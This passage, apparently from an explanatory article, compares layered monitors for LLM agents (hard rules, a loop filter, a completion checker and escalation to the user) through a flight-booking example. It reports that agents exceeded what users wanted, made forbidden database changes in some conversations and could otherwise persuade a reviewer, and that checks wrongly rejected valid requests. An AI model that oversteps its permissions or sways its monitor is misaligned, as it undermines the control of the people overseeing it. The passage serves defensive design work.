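The rule works best at step 4, but only because someone foresaw a wrong date. VeriMAP could do equally well if the planner made the hold a separate sub-task. Otherwise, the retry could buy a second seat. The authorisation monitor might catch the wrong date if it compares the payment closely with the user's request, much as OpenAI's reviewer is supposed to consider the user's intent, but the monitor's main purpose is to prevent harm.

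### Combining the designs

Since these monitors miss different errors, a developer can assign each one to the part of the run it handles best. Claude Code's auto mode does this with three tiers, according to *claude code auto mode sonnet classifier*, a summary of its design. Safe tools run without review. Edits to project files also skip review, because version control can undo them. Riskier actions go to a model that makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. This model reads the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of actions and missed 17% of the actions that went further than the user wanted.

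A booking agent could have four layers:

- Hard rules check the date, price and recipient before the agent holds a seat, pays or sends an email.
- A loop filter compares tool calls and their results, and calls a model only if they keep repeating.
- A completion model compares the original request with the booking record and the Sent folder when the executor proposes to finish.
- The user decides if no available flight meets the request.

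In the flight run, the rules would block the Saturday hold, the filter would not flag the useful second search, and the completion model would detect the unsent email. This might take two model calls beyond the executor's own, one for each time the executor proposes to finish. A supervisor that reviewed every step would need at least eight.

The rules should run outside the executor, so that enforcing them doesn't depend on it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this and shows that such rules can cover sequences of actions as well as single ones. One example rule requires an email to every attendee directly after each change to a calendar event.

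The layers also need an order of priority. If no direct Friday flight costs less than $300, the price rule blocks every payment and the completion model classifies the task as unfinished. The executor will then loop unless an accurate report that the booking was impossible also counts as completing the task.

Adding more layers of checks doesn't necessarily reduce errors. Im tested three layers that could intervene before a database change: one checked the evidence, one asked the agent to correct a rejected change, and one handed the conversation to a person. Without them, the agent made a forbidden change in 11.1% of conversations, and adding them didn't significantly reduce that rate. In the conversations Im traced, the checks rejected valid requests because the summary they relied on left out details such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity.

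No one seems to have tested the four-layer design directly against a single supervisor that reviews every step. A developer could run both on the same tasks, then switch off one layer at a time to find out which layers prevent failures and which only add cost.
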